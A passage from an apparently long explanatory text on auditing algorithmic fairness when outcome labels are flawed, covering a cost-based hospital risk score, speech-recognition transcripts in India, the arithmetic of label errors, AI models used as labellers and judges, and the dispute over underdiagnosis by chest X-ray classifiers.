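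No test that uses bills as its only outcome data could have exposed the problem. A second hospital might give everyone the treatment they need, and its patients with $4,500 bills might have milder illnesses than its patients with $6,000 bills. Its records of scores, bills and groups could still be identical to the first hospital's, so every error rate and calibration test would give the same result at both, even though only the first hospital passes over people who are just as ill as those it helps.

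Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, explain this by separating two steps in building such a system. Developers first adopt a measurement model, often just by choosing a label, and then train a prediction model to predict that label. Testing the system on patients left out of the training data checks only the prediction model. To check the measurement model, Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which involves asking what concerns would remain if the system predicted its label perfectly. For a perfect predictor of bills, one concern is that some sick people don't get treated, so their bills don't reflect their illness. Another is that a care programme can improve patients' health while adding to their bills.

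### Comparing the score with other measures of health

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, turned the study's method into a procedure for other organisations. The auditor first states what the system should predict, given the decision it informs. For a care programme, this is the need for care that extra help could meet. The auditor then sorts patients into bands by score and plots each group's average on a measure of health within each band. If the groups' lines coincide, patients with equal scores are, on average, equally healthy by that measure, whatever their group. The auditor repeats the plot with other measures of health, using the same scores.

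The researchers compared the health of Black and white patients with the same risk score. They first counted active chronic illnesses, then looked at blood pressure and laboratory results for long-term blood sugar, cholesterol, creatinine (which is high in kidney trouble) and hematocrit (which is low in anaemia). On most of these measures, and at most levels of risk, Black patients were sicker than white patients.

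Guerdan and colleagues describe a related method, outcome cross-validation, in which developers train a model on one proxy and test it against others that experts consider reasonable. The method depends heavily on the choice of proxies. The number of appointments a patient attends, for example, would probably have agreed well with cost, because both depend similarly on access to care.

Sometimes no suitable measure exists and the auditor has to build one. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with an emergency department that sorted arriving patients using the Emergency Severity Index, a score based partly on how many resources a patient is likely to use. Resource use also varies with race and insurance. Doctors and nurses therefore listed the conditions they would least want to miss, and the team translated the list into diagnoses, test results and outcomes in the hospital's records. By these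 measures, the index was much better at identifying critical conditions in white patients than in Black patients. The team concentrated on missed cases because a first examination uses few resources, while missing an emergency can do serious harm. In a care programme with limited places, by contrast, each place given to someone who doesn't need it is unavailable to someone who does.

### Diagnoses also depend on seeing a doctor

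Diagnoses are an imperfect check on medical bills because people must reach a doctor to get either. Laboratory results have the same limitation, since they exist only for patients who had the tests. Obermeyer and colleagues concede this and say auditors should therefore compare the score with as many measures as they can.

Agreement between diagnoses and laboratory results is still evidence of a disparity, because their faults are partly different. If Black patients have less access to doctors, more of their illnesses will go undiagnosed, and the recorded gap of one illness will be too small. For the true gap to be zero, white patients at the threshold would need to have, on average, one more undiagnosed illness than Black patients, which is hard to believe of the group that gets more care. Laboratory results could instead exaggerate the gap. If doctors test Black patients only when they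 are already very ill, the results will make Black patients in general look sicker than they are. So the disparity could be false only if white patients had that many more undiagnosed illnesses and selective testing also happened to exaggerate the gap in laboratory results.

Even when these measures agree, they all leave out people who never see a doctor. They also don't show who would benefit most from the programme. A count of illnesses gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure, and some very sick patients may gain little from an extra nurse.

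One of the playbook team's partners wanted to find people with high blood sugar for a diet and exercise programme. It trained a model only on patients with test results, rather than following the common approach of treating everyone without a result as if their blood sugar were normal. It then used the model to predict blood sugar for untested people and planned to send home testing kits to those at highest predicted risk. In early results, the people the model picked out were disproportionately people of colour and residents of poorer neighbourhoods. The kits will show whether those predictions are right, but to estimate how many cases the records miss overall, the partner would also have to test some untested people at random.

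### The developer's response

Optum repeated the analysis on a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients and confirmed the disparity. By its count, Black patients had nearly 50,000 more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of chronic illnesses. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* reports that this cut the excess by 84%, to about 8,000.

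Optum was less accommodating in public. It welcomed the finding that its model was "highly predictive of cost" but called the study's conclusions misleading, because hospitals should also consider other data and the doctor's judgement. It later told the magazine Undark, in a statement quoted by Massive Science, that the study had "grossly mischaracterized" the tool based on one health system's incorrect use. Cynthia Burghard, an outside analyst, similarly asked in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it.

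The national replication largely resolves the concern that the scores behaved unusually at one hospital. It doesn't show how other hospitals used them, and doctors elsewhere may have corrected some of the errors. Optum's point about accuracy is no defence, since nobody disputed that the model predicted cost. New York's regulators evidently agreed. In October 2019, they told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to GovTech's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*.

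Writers often confuse the study's simulated correction with the effect of a better label. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) sensibly ask that audits name the proxies a system uses and justify them. But they write that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of selected patients to 46.5%. That figure comes from the simulation, which swapped patients in only one direction, replacing white patients with Black ones. When the researchers retrained the model on a better label, the change was smaller.

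| What the model learned to predict | Black share of the high-priority group |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14% |
| Avoidable cost | 21% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 27% |

All three labels came from data the health system already held. The choice of label changed the Black share by up to 13 percentage points, so an audit that accepts the developer's label does not examine a decision that greatly affects who gets help. Tax authorities make a similar choice when they decide what kind of error their audits should detect.

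### Choosing inputs when the label is flawed

A hospital may have no better label than cost. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that it may then get better predictions of illness by giving the model less information. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the inputs that the model already uses, and Z a possible extra input. If the model's prediction is linear in Z, adding Z cannot improve its average squared error on the true outcome, and will generally make it worse, when

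sign Cov(Y, Z | X) = −sign Cov(Y′, Z | X)

In words, among people who are alike on X, a higher Z goes with more of the proxy but less of the true outcome, or the reverse. Last year's spending could be such an input. Of two patients with the same recorded illnesses, the one who spent more last year will probably spend more next year too. If the extra spending paid for good treatment, that patient may also be less likely to get worse, but a model trained on cost would still rank them higher. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to the inputs, extra information does no harm.

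The researchers tested the idea on a synthetic version of the 2019 data, released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic details, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. For each model, they counted the selected patients who had at least three chronic illnesses the following year. The smaller model selected more of these high-need patients and more Black patients, however many places the programme had.

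An auditor who judged the two models by how well they predicted cost would expect the larger one to do better, and might recommend it even though it finds fewer sick people. Obermeyer and colleagues advise auditors to worry about the target rather than the inputs, because Impact Pro produced its disparity without using race. That advice is sound when a better target is available. Otherwise, the choice of inputs can reduce the damage, but to use the formula the auditor must know how Z relates to the true outcome, which can't be learned from the cost data. Even a small sample of patients with a reliable measure of illness would help settle the question.

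### US rules on biased health-care tools

A 2024 federal rule prohibits health-care providers that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* that the rule doesn't cover tools for billing or administration. It would therefore seem to cover a cost predictor when a hospital uses it to choose patients, but not when the hospital uses it for budgeting. In October 2025 a court struck down the gender-identity provisions of the wider regulation, but a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in force.

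A second change may matter more for such audits. The US health department no longer uses disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, intentionally or not. The 2019 study documented this kind of harm but offered no evidence of intent, so a similar audit would presumably no longer be enough for the department to find a Title VI violation.

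## Speech recognition in India: a disparity produced by transcription errors

Arrest records and medical bills exist before an audit begins, but nobody keeps a comparable record of what people say to speech recognition software, which turns speech into text. Auditors therefore pay people to transcribe recordings, and these reference transcripts serve as the labels. Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, found a gap between urban and rural speakers that disappeared once they corrected the transcripts.

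### Urban transcribers and rural speakers

Mishra and Gorana set out to repeat in India a 2020 American audit led by Allison Koenecke, which had found that commercial speech-recognition systems made 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. They used recordings of 112 high-school and college students from urban and rural areas speaking conversational English, their second language. The researchers ran the recordings through systems from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. To write the reference transcripts, they hired experienced freelancers whose education was similar to that of annotators at Indian labelling firms.

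The standard measure is the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I)/N

where S, D and I are the numbers of words that the software substituted, left out and added, and N is the number of words in the reference transcript. Suppose a student says "she go to school" and the software writes exactly that. If the transcriber wrote "she goes to school", the software has one error in four words, or 25%.

The systems appeared much less accurate for rural speakers when scored against the freelancers' raw transcripts. The research team then corrected the transcripts in two passes, first undoing the freelancers' grammatical corrections, paraphrases and shortened sentences, then restoring fillers such as "umm" and half-spoken words. Each system's average error rate fell by about 10% (the paper doesn't make clear whether this means percentage points), to about 10 errors per 100 words. Only the rural results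 improved, and the gap disappeared. The rural students had used more non-standard grammar, such as misplaced articles and incomplete sentences. The urban transcribers had corrected it despite instructions not to, while the software transcribed what the students said.

The recordings and systems stayed the same, so the change in the gap must have come from the changes to the transcripts. It is harder to say how often this happens elsewhere. The sample was small, and the paper shows the gap in a plot without giving a figure for it or the number of rural students. It describes cleaning the transcripts as expensive but gives no cost. The reviewers belonged to the research team and may have been influenced by the software's text if they could see it while correcting the transcripts.

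The result is also historical, since it describes three systems as they were in 2021. In *Voice of India*, Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026) tested 14 newer systems on phone conversations by 36,691 people in 15 Indian languages. Their scoring doesn't count valid spelling variants as errors. Average error rates still ranged from about 4% in the district of Nainital to 44% in Mannarakkat, and tended to be lower in big cities. Much of this variation is between languages. The best system overall, for example, had an error rate of 5% in Hindi and 25% in Maithili. These figures don't contradict the 2021 result, which concerned English, but they show that large regional gaps can remain when speech is transcribed carefully.

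### More than one correct transcript

The freelancers broke their instructions, but people sometimes want a transcript with tidied grammar, for instance in the minutes of a meeting. For *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (2024), Heuser, Kendall and colleagues collected four professional transcripts of the same ten hours of African American English. Any two differed by 10% to 20% of words, as much as the output of many speech recognition systems differs from reference transcripts. Much of the difference came from whether transcribers kept fillers and false starts, and some from whether they kept the dialect's grammar.

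The choice of reference transcript can change a measured disparity. Choi, Teleki and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single Ground Truth*, compared speakers with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often causes hesitations and restarts. One system, which writes down every hesitation, had an error rate 13.5 points higher for people with non-fluent aphasia than for people without aphasia when the reference transcripts also kept hesitations, and 21.7 points higher when the transcripts were tidied. For a newer version that tidies its output, the gap was 23.6 points with full transcripts and 13.8 with tidied ones.

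Choi and colleagues recommend reporting the range of error rates across legitimate conventions, which prevents an auditor from picking a flattering one. But when the software's purpose is known, some results should count more than others. A clinic that studies hesitations needs the full transcript, so a system that drops them makes real errors there. These gaps are all at least 13 points, so the choice of convention can't explain the whole disparity. Some newer test sets make such comparisons easier, including *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (2026), a collection of Hindi speech from 102 districts with three independent transcripts of each recording.

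### The arithmetic of label errors

The effect of wrong labels is easiest to calculate for a yes-or-no task. Suppose software on a bank's phone line decides whether a caller said "yes" or "no". Let e be the software's true error rate and l the label error rate. Assume for now that the two errors are independent, so the labeller is equally likely to mislabel a call whether the software is right or wrong.

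The auditor counts an error whenever the software and the label differ. This happens if the software is wrong and the label is right, or the other way round. If both are wrong they agree, because there is only one wrong answer, and the auditor counts the software as correct. The measured error rate m is therefore

m = e(1 − l) + l(1 − e) = e(1 − 2l) + l

Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give a version for any number of categories. With two categories, a system that is equally accurate for everyone can appear to discriminate:

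| | Urban callers | Rural callers |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate of the software | 10% | 10% |
| Label error rate | 2% | 8% |
| Software wrong, label right | 9.8% | 9.2% |
| Software right, label wrong | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| Measured error rate | 11.6% | 16.4% |

The 4.8-point gap comes from calls that the software got right and the labeller got wrong. Label errors that are equally common in both groups instead shrink a real gap. If the true error rates are 10% and 20%, and 5% of labels are wrong in each group, the measured rates are 14% and 23%, a gap of 9 points instead of 10.

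An auditor who knows the label error rate can reverse the calculation:

e = (m − l)/(1 − 2l)

For rural callers, (0.164 − 0.08)/0.84 gives the correct 10%. The label error rate must be below 50%, since at 50% the labels are no better than coin tosses. The auditor also needs a separate label error rate for each group. Using the average of 5% for both groups would give corrected error rates of 7.3% and 12.7%, and the false gap would grow from 4.8 to 5.3 points.

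### When labellers and software make the same mistakes

The correction depends on independence. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, assume it when they calculate how many imperfect labels are worth one perfect label, and derive only upper and lower bounds on the error rate without it. If k is the share of calls on which the software and the label are both wrong, the measured error rate is

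m = e + l − 2k

If the labeller's errors and the software's errors are independent, k = el, or 0.8% of the rural calls. Suppose instead that both make errors on the same accent, and the software is also wrong on half of the wrongly labelled calls. Then k is 4% and the measured error rate is 10%, which happens to be correct. The auditor applies the correction anyway, expecting label errors to have inflated the measured rate, and gets 2.4%.

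If the software is wrong on every mislabelled call, the measured rate is 2% and the corrected rate is −7%. A negative error rate is impossible, so the result at least shows that the assumption is false. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) similarly uses impossible results to reject groups of classifiers whose mistakes are too closely related for its method, although weaker relationships can still go unnoticed.

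An auditor who knows the label error rate but nothing about k can only conclude that the true error rate lies between |m − l| and m + l. For the measured rates in the table, that range is 9.6% to 13.6% for urban callers and 8.4% to 24.4% for rural callers. The ranges overlap, so either group could have the higher true rate.

The problem is worse for very accurate systems. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, consider two spam filters with true error rates of 0.5% and 1%, tested on labels of which 6% are wrong. The first filter's measured error rate could be from 5.5% to 6.5% and the second's from 5% to 7%, so the worse filter may look better.

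In the Indian study, the transcribers changed grammar that the software left alone, and this mismatch produced a false gap in 2021. If the software had also tidied grammar, its output would have matched the faulty transcripts, and its changes to the rural students' words would not have counted as errors. Careless transcripts could realistically hide a real gap in this way today. Choi and colleagues note that Whisper, a popular open system, tends to tidy text. Heuser and colleagues found that software from the transcription company Rev produced transcripts most like those of Rev's own transcribers, on whose work it was trained.

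### Checking the labels

A common way to check labels is to have two people label the same items separately and count how often they disagree. On a yes-or-no task, if each is wrong at rate l and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 2l(1 − l) of the items. A label error rate of 8% would produce 14.7% disagreement, so an auditor can estimate the error rate from the disagreement rate. But this estimate will be too low if the two people tend to make the same mistakes.

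Disagreement between two people's labels can understate their error rates if they make the same mistakes, as happened in Cormack and Kołcz's data. Each of 80,476 emails had labels from two volunteers and a more careful label from the organisers of a spam-filtering competition. The volunteers disagreed on 10.1% of the emails. If their mistakes were independent, each would have been wrong about 5.3% of the time, but measured against the organisers' labels, each was wrong about 6.9% of the time. Both volunteers chose the same wrong label on 1,467 emails, almost four times as many as independent mistakes would produce. Transcribers could share far more mistakes than this. If two urban transcribers both change "she go" to "she goes", comparing their transcripts will not reveal the error, and a third transcriber with the same habit would make the auditor more confident in the wrong transcript.

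A better check is to have an expert relabel a random sample from each group. The expert should see neither the original label nor the software's output and, for rural speech, should know how people in the area talk. The new labels show how often the old ones were wrong in each group and how often the software made the same mistake. They also give the software's error rate without the formula.

The sample has to be random. Rechecking only the items on which the software and the label disagree corrects the labelling mistakes that count against the software but leaves those that count in its favour. In the example where k is 4%, an expert who rechecked every disagreement would find a rural error rate of 6% instead of 10%.

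The number of calls to relabel depends on how small a gap the auditor needs to detect. If the true error rate is 10% in both groups, relabelling 200 calls in each gives a 95% interval of about 6 percentage points either side of the measured gap, which is too wide to rule out the false gap of 4.8 points. Relabelling 1,000 calls in each narrows this to about 2.6 points either side. The cheap labels can still add some precision if the auditor uses the expert's sample to correct their average error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this method to labels from AI models.

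### AI models as labellers

Many evaluators now use an AI model to write the labels. Bhogale and colleagues had speech recognition systems draft their reference transcripts, which a native speaker then verified and other annotators checked in six further rounds. For four of the languages, the drafts came from Indic Conformer, one of the systems under test. Indic Conformer had the lowest or second-lowest error rate in each of those four languages, but never ranked above fourth in the other 11. This may be because some of its mistakes survived the checks and counted as correct. The researchers may also have chosen it for the languages it handled best, and it faced fewer rival systems in some of them.

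Evaluators also use AI models to judge whether another system's answers are right. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that agreeing with human experts most of the time, the usual defence of these judges, is weak evidence that they are reliable. A judge that agrees with verified labels 95% of the time can overstate or understate a system's accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. If it overstates accuracy for one group and understates it for another, it can create or hide a gap of up to 10 points.

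An evaluator can correct this by having experts verify some of the judge's decisions. Dorner and colleagues ask how many expert labels the judge then saves. They prove that, for yes-or-no scores and a random sample of items, the judge can multiply the effective number of expert labels by no more than

1/(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the verified ones. If the judge agrees with the verified verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system is right, ρ² is at most 0.5. Even an unlimited supply of the judge's verdicts is then worth, at best, a doubling of the expert labels.

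An example shows where the limit comes from. A system gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and a judge assessing them is also right 90% of the time. If the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, only half of its rejections are correct. This gives a ρ² of 0.44, which makes each expert label as useful as 1.8 labels. If the judge instead approves every answer, it still agrees with the experts 90% of the time, but its verdicts don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

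The condition matters because people often use an older model to judge a new and better one. In the experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the savings with yes-or-no verdicts stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give probabilities helped a little. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the evaluated system, the limit rises to four. A strong current model could therefore save much more when it labels data for an audit of a simple classifier, as long as it can work out the true answer from the data. The theorem also covers human labellers, so poorly trained annotators may add little to a small set of expert labels.

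*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses an AI judge's predictions to rank models with less uncertainty, so evaluators need fewer human ratings for the same precision. They still need some, because the rate of human rating could fall towards zero only if the judge were perfect.

Uneven accuracy remains a concern for audits. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) finds that most evaluators either treat a judge's output as the truth or apply rough corrections, and warns that results can be biased if the judge is more accurate on some parts of the data than on others. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured how susceptible judges are to 12 kinds of bias. The susceptibility scores for OpenAI's o4-mini (2025) were 25.5% for race and 18.9% for gender, compared with 12.3% overall. A judge with such biases could by itself produce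 a difference between groups in an audit's results.

Sometimes a model labels the test data as well as the training data. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), the training and test labels for a classifier called Laya came from the same source. A separate labeller disputed 37 of the test labels, about 3.5%. Laya was wrong on 40% of the disputed items and 12% of the rest, but counting either label as correct would have raised its accuracy only from 86.9% to 88.0%. This check would still miss any mistakes that both labellers made. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored only 15 of 54 test cases on code quality. A model calibrated to those scores labelled the other 39, so the measured agreement is mostly agreement with another model.

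Correcting a judge's known bias is also risky without verified labels. AI judges often give longer answers higher scores, and an evaluator can adjust for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) finds that this adjustment helps when length is unrelated to quality. In a set of machine-written summaries that people had scored, however, longer summaries tended to be better, and the judge identified only 43% of the best summaries after the adjustment, down from 52%.

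## Chest X-ray systems: a dispute over labels and patient samples

The largest public collections of chest X-rays get their labels from software that reads radiologists' reports. A 2021 audit based on such labels found that AI classifiers missed disease more often in women, Black patients and other under-served groups. Critics replied the next year that faulty labels and differences between the groups' patients could produce such a result.

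### The 2021 audit

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on three public collections of chest X-rays, separately and combined.

| Collection | Hospital | Years | Images | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 2011–2016 | 371,858 | 65,079 |
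| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 2002–2017 | 223,648 | 64,740 |
| ChestX-ray14 | Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 30,805 |

The researchers set aside a random part of each collection for testing. They were concerned about triage, where a sick patient whom the classifier marks as clear may wait longest for a doctor. They therefore took the images whose labels recorded a disease and measured the share that the classifier marked "no finding". They named this share, which is the false negative rate for disease, the underdiagnosis rate.

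In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for female patients, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients who belonged to two of these groups often had higher rates than those in only one. In CheXpert and the combined data, female and younger patients again had the highest rates. In the NIH data, however, men and people over 80 had the highest rates. The researchers suspected that small numbers and an unusual sample explained the difference, since the NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses that its institutes are studying.

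The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms, so the classifiers leaned towards labelling these patients healthy. If the classifiers had simply been less reliable for these groups, they would have made more errors of both kinds.

Newer systems show large differences too. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* measured the same rate on MIMIC images and found a gap of around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. But it also used the "no finding" label, so it can't show whether the label causes the gap.

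### From a radiologist's report to a label

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes the labelling software, which also supplied the labels for MIMIC-CXR. The software first searches the summary of a report for phrases that radiologists have listed, such as names for fluid around the lungs. It then applies rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. For example, "no pleural effusion" is negative, while "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) is uncertain. Finally, it records a disease as present if any mention of it is positive, and labels the report "no finding" if no disease has a positive or uncertain mention.

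Two radiologists labelled 1,000 reports by hand to test the software. The test used the F1 score, which combines the share of the software's labels that are right with the share of real cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. The software scored at least 0.85 for recognising mentions of 13 of the 14 observations. It scored 0.77 for the other, "no finding", probably because one mistake about any disease can make this label wrong. In a later test on MIMIC-CXR, it scored only 0.54 for "no finding".

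The CheXpert test measures whether the software labeled the reports correctly, not whether the reports were right about the patients. An earlier paper led by Seyyed-Kalantari, *CheXclusion* (2020), called such labels "silver" at best. The definition of "no finding" also varies. Irvin and colleagues withhold the label if a report says that a disease is possible, whereas Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues describe treating uncertain mentions as negative. A patient with possible pneumonia and no other disease would therefore be labeled "no finding" under the second scheme but not the first.

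### How different patients can produce the gap

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, list three ways the groups' data may differ. The groups may contain different kinds of patients, for instance of different ages. Disease may be more common in one group than in another. Or radiologists may have missed disease more often in some groups, so that the same shadow on an X-ray is labelled differently in different groups. If the groups differ only in their patients or in how common disease is, reweighting the sample or adjusting thresholds can help. Inconsistent labels are much harder to correct for. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker saw new labels as the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one.

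The share of CheXpert images labeled "no finding" varies greatly with age. Among Black women, 9% of those over 40 have this label, compared with 21% of those under 40. For white women, the figures are 7% and 15%.

An invented example shows why this matters even if every label is correct. Suppose 60% of healthy chests look normal on an X-ray, 30% look doubtful and 10% look abnormal. For chests with disease, the shares are 5%, 15% and 80%. These figures are the same at every age. The classifier correctly estimates the chance that a chest is healthy, using signs of age in the image, and reports "no finding" if the chance is at least 30%.

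| | Black women over 40 | Black women under 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with healthy chests | 9% | 21% |
| Chance that a normal-looking chest is healthy | 54% | 76% |
| Chance that a doubtful-looking chest is healthy | 17% | 35% |
| Images that the classifier calls "no finding" | Normal-looking only | Normal-looking and doubtful |
| Sick patients missed | 5% | 20% |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 40% | 10% |

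The classifier misses disease four times as often in the younger women and raises fewer false alarms for them, as in the audit. This pattern is therefore evidence against random noise, but it doesn't show that the classifier learned from biased doctors to overlook disease.

Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) published a second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, alongside the first. Confounding occurs when another difference between two groups, such as age, explains the gap between them. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had excluded patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people, because age could confound the comparison. Age could also affect the comparisons by race and Medicaid status if those groups were younger than the others.

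### Which label errors could produce the gap

Bernhardt and colleagues' most damaging argument is that the test images came from the same collections as the training images. If radiologists underdiagnosed one group, the test labels contain the same mistakes that the classifier learned. Those labels may make an unfair classifier look fair or a fair one look unfair.

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women have a disease, and that radiologists missed it in 20 of the women. A fair classifier finds 90% of cases in both sexes. It misses 8 of the 80 women labeled as having the disease, or 10%, the same rate as for men. It also finds the disease in 18 of the 20 women whom the radiologists missed, but these would count as false alarms in an audit that uses the radiologists' labels. The classifier would appear to overdiagnose women, the opposite of what the 2021 audit found.

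A classifier that copied the radiologists would call all 20 of those women healthy, which would match their labels. It would miss 28 of the 100 sick women and 10 of the 100 sick men, but the measured underdiagnosis rate would be 10% for both. So missed diagnoses are more likely to have hidden part of a real gap than to have produced the 2021 result.

The opposite error, labeling a healthy chest as diseased, can create a false gap between groups. Suppose that, in each age group, 77% of the "no finding" labels are right and 77% of healthy chests get that label, consistent with the software's F1 score on CheXpert. Even a perfect classifier would then appear to miss disease in 2.3% of the Black women over 40 and 6.1% of those under 40, because the younger group has more healthy chests for the software to mislabel. If both shares were 54%, as the score on MIMIC-CXR might suggest, the apparent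 miss rates would be 4.5% and 12.2%.

### The original authors' answer

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had anticipated some of this. In their 2021 paper, they accept that the labels may contain doctors' biases and note that nobody had tested the labelling software separately for each group. But they think the measured gap adds to doctors' mistakes, because the classifier was failing to detect disease that doctors had found. They also argue that differences between groups in how common disease is don't excuse unequal underdiagnosis, since a sick patient classified as healthy suffers the same harm whatever the cause.

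This second argument is sound when the labels are right. In the invented example, the classifier really does miss 20% of the sick younger women. The remedy still depends on the cause, because a stricter threshold for younger women would reduce the misses in that example but wouldn't correct wrong labels. The researchers had doubts about separate thresholds, because combining race, sex, age and insurance produces many small groups, and people don't always report their race consistently. These objections are weaker for thresholds based on age alone.

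Two members of the 2021 audit team also worked on *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022). This study again found more underdiagnosis of Black patients than of white patients at a fixed threshold in MIMIC-CXR. But it found no significant difference between the two groups in calibration or in AUC, which measures how well the scores separate healthy patients from sick ones. This suggests that much of the racial gap came from where the threshold was set. The classifiers had a much lower AUC for older patients, although the 2021 audit had found the most underdiagnosis among the young.

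Zhang and colleagues also had a radiologist check 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the software had labelled "no finding". Label quality did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, though label bias may explain some of the poor performance for patients over 80. The check provides useful evidence about sick patients wrongly labelled "no finding". But the underdiagnosis rate uses only images with a disease label, and the check included none of those, so it could not detect healthy chests wrongly labelled as diseased, which would inflate the rate. Rereading a report also could not reveal disease that its author had overlooked.

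The 2021 audit showed that widely used training methods and data produce classifiers whose error rates, measured against the labels, differ between groups. That is reason enough for a hospital to check a classifier before using it for triage. Bernhardt and colleagues showed that the audit could not identify the cause of these differences, but they did not claim that the classifiers were fair. Getting the cause wrong can lead to a harmful fix. When Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers to have equal error rates, the methods that succeeded did so by making performance worse for every group.

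The comparisons by race also leave out the kind of patients for whom a hospital might use automated triage. MIMIC-CXR records race and insurance only for patients who entered intensive care, so the comparisons exclude about 100,000 images from people seen only in the emergency department.

### Looking for label bias without correct labels

Radiologists could settle much of the dispute by relabelling images from every group, but *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as impractical on a large scale. Expert-labelled collections often contain fewer than 1,000 images. One alternative is to search the existing labels for signs of bias.

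*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, whose test on face photographs appeared earlier, does this for outlines that people have drawn around objects in images. The method has five steps:

1. Divide the images into five parts. Train a model on four parts and use it to predict the fifth, then repeat until every image has a prediction from a model that never saw its outline.
2. Set a confidence threshold for "object" and another for "background". Each is the average probability that the model gives to the label on pixels where the annotator used it.
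3. Mark a pixel as a suspected error if the model confidently assigns it the other label.
4. For each image, divide the number of suspected errors by the number of pixels inside either the annotator's outline or the model's. Average the results within each group and compare the groups.
5. Check the direction of the errors by subtracting the pixels that the annotator seems to have wrongly left out from those wrongly included, then dividing by the same total.

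If an annotator's outline contains 80 pixels and the model confidently outlines those 80 and 20 more, the suspected error rate is 20/100, or 20%. The direction is −20%, meaning the annotator's outline seems too small.

When the researchers shrank half the outlines on women's faces, the method's result was −6.1%, which was in the correct direction. When they shrank all of them, the result weakened to −2.9%, although the bias was now at its worst. This happened because the model had learned to draw small outlines for women, so its predictions matched the faulty labels. Measured against the original outlines, the model's error rate was 18.4% for women and 2.2% for men.

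Results from other tests were less clear. On microscope images of cells, the suspected error rate for one group stayed near 10% whether none or all of its images had outlines that were about 4% too large. On photographs of skin lesions, the rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before the researchers added any bias. The annotators may have outlined lesions on darker skin less accurately, or the images may have been harder for the model. A fourth collection, also of skin lesions, showed signs of label error but had no verified outlines to check them against.

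The researchers therefore treat the results as signs of possible bias, not measured error rates. The same caution would apply to chest X-rays. A model's predictions would probably differ from the labels more often for older patients, whose images are harder to classify, even if their labels were no less accurate. And if radiologists had consistently overlooked a disease in young women, a model trained on their labels would probably miss it too.

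The face experiment also confirms Bernhardt and colleagues' warning that a fair system can look unfair. The researchers measured accuracy as the area where two outlines overlap, divided by the total area they cover. After the researchers shrank half of the women's outlines, a corrected model reduced the accuracy gap between men and women from 5.5 points to 0.5, as measured against the true outlines. The gap rose from 11.5 points to 12.0 when measured against the biased outlines, so an auditor without the true outlines would have rejected the correction.

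### Getting more from a few expert labels

An auditor can also ignore the doubtful labels and pay experts to label a small number of patients well. The results are then prone to chance error, because a few hundred patients may include very few sick people from some groups. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2026) presents *Infairness*, a method that reduces this error by also using data from the unlabelled patients.

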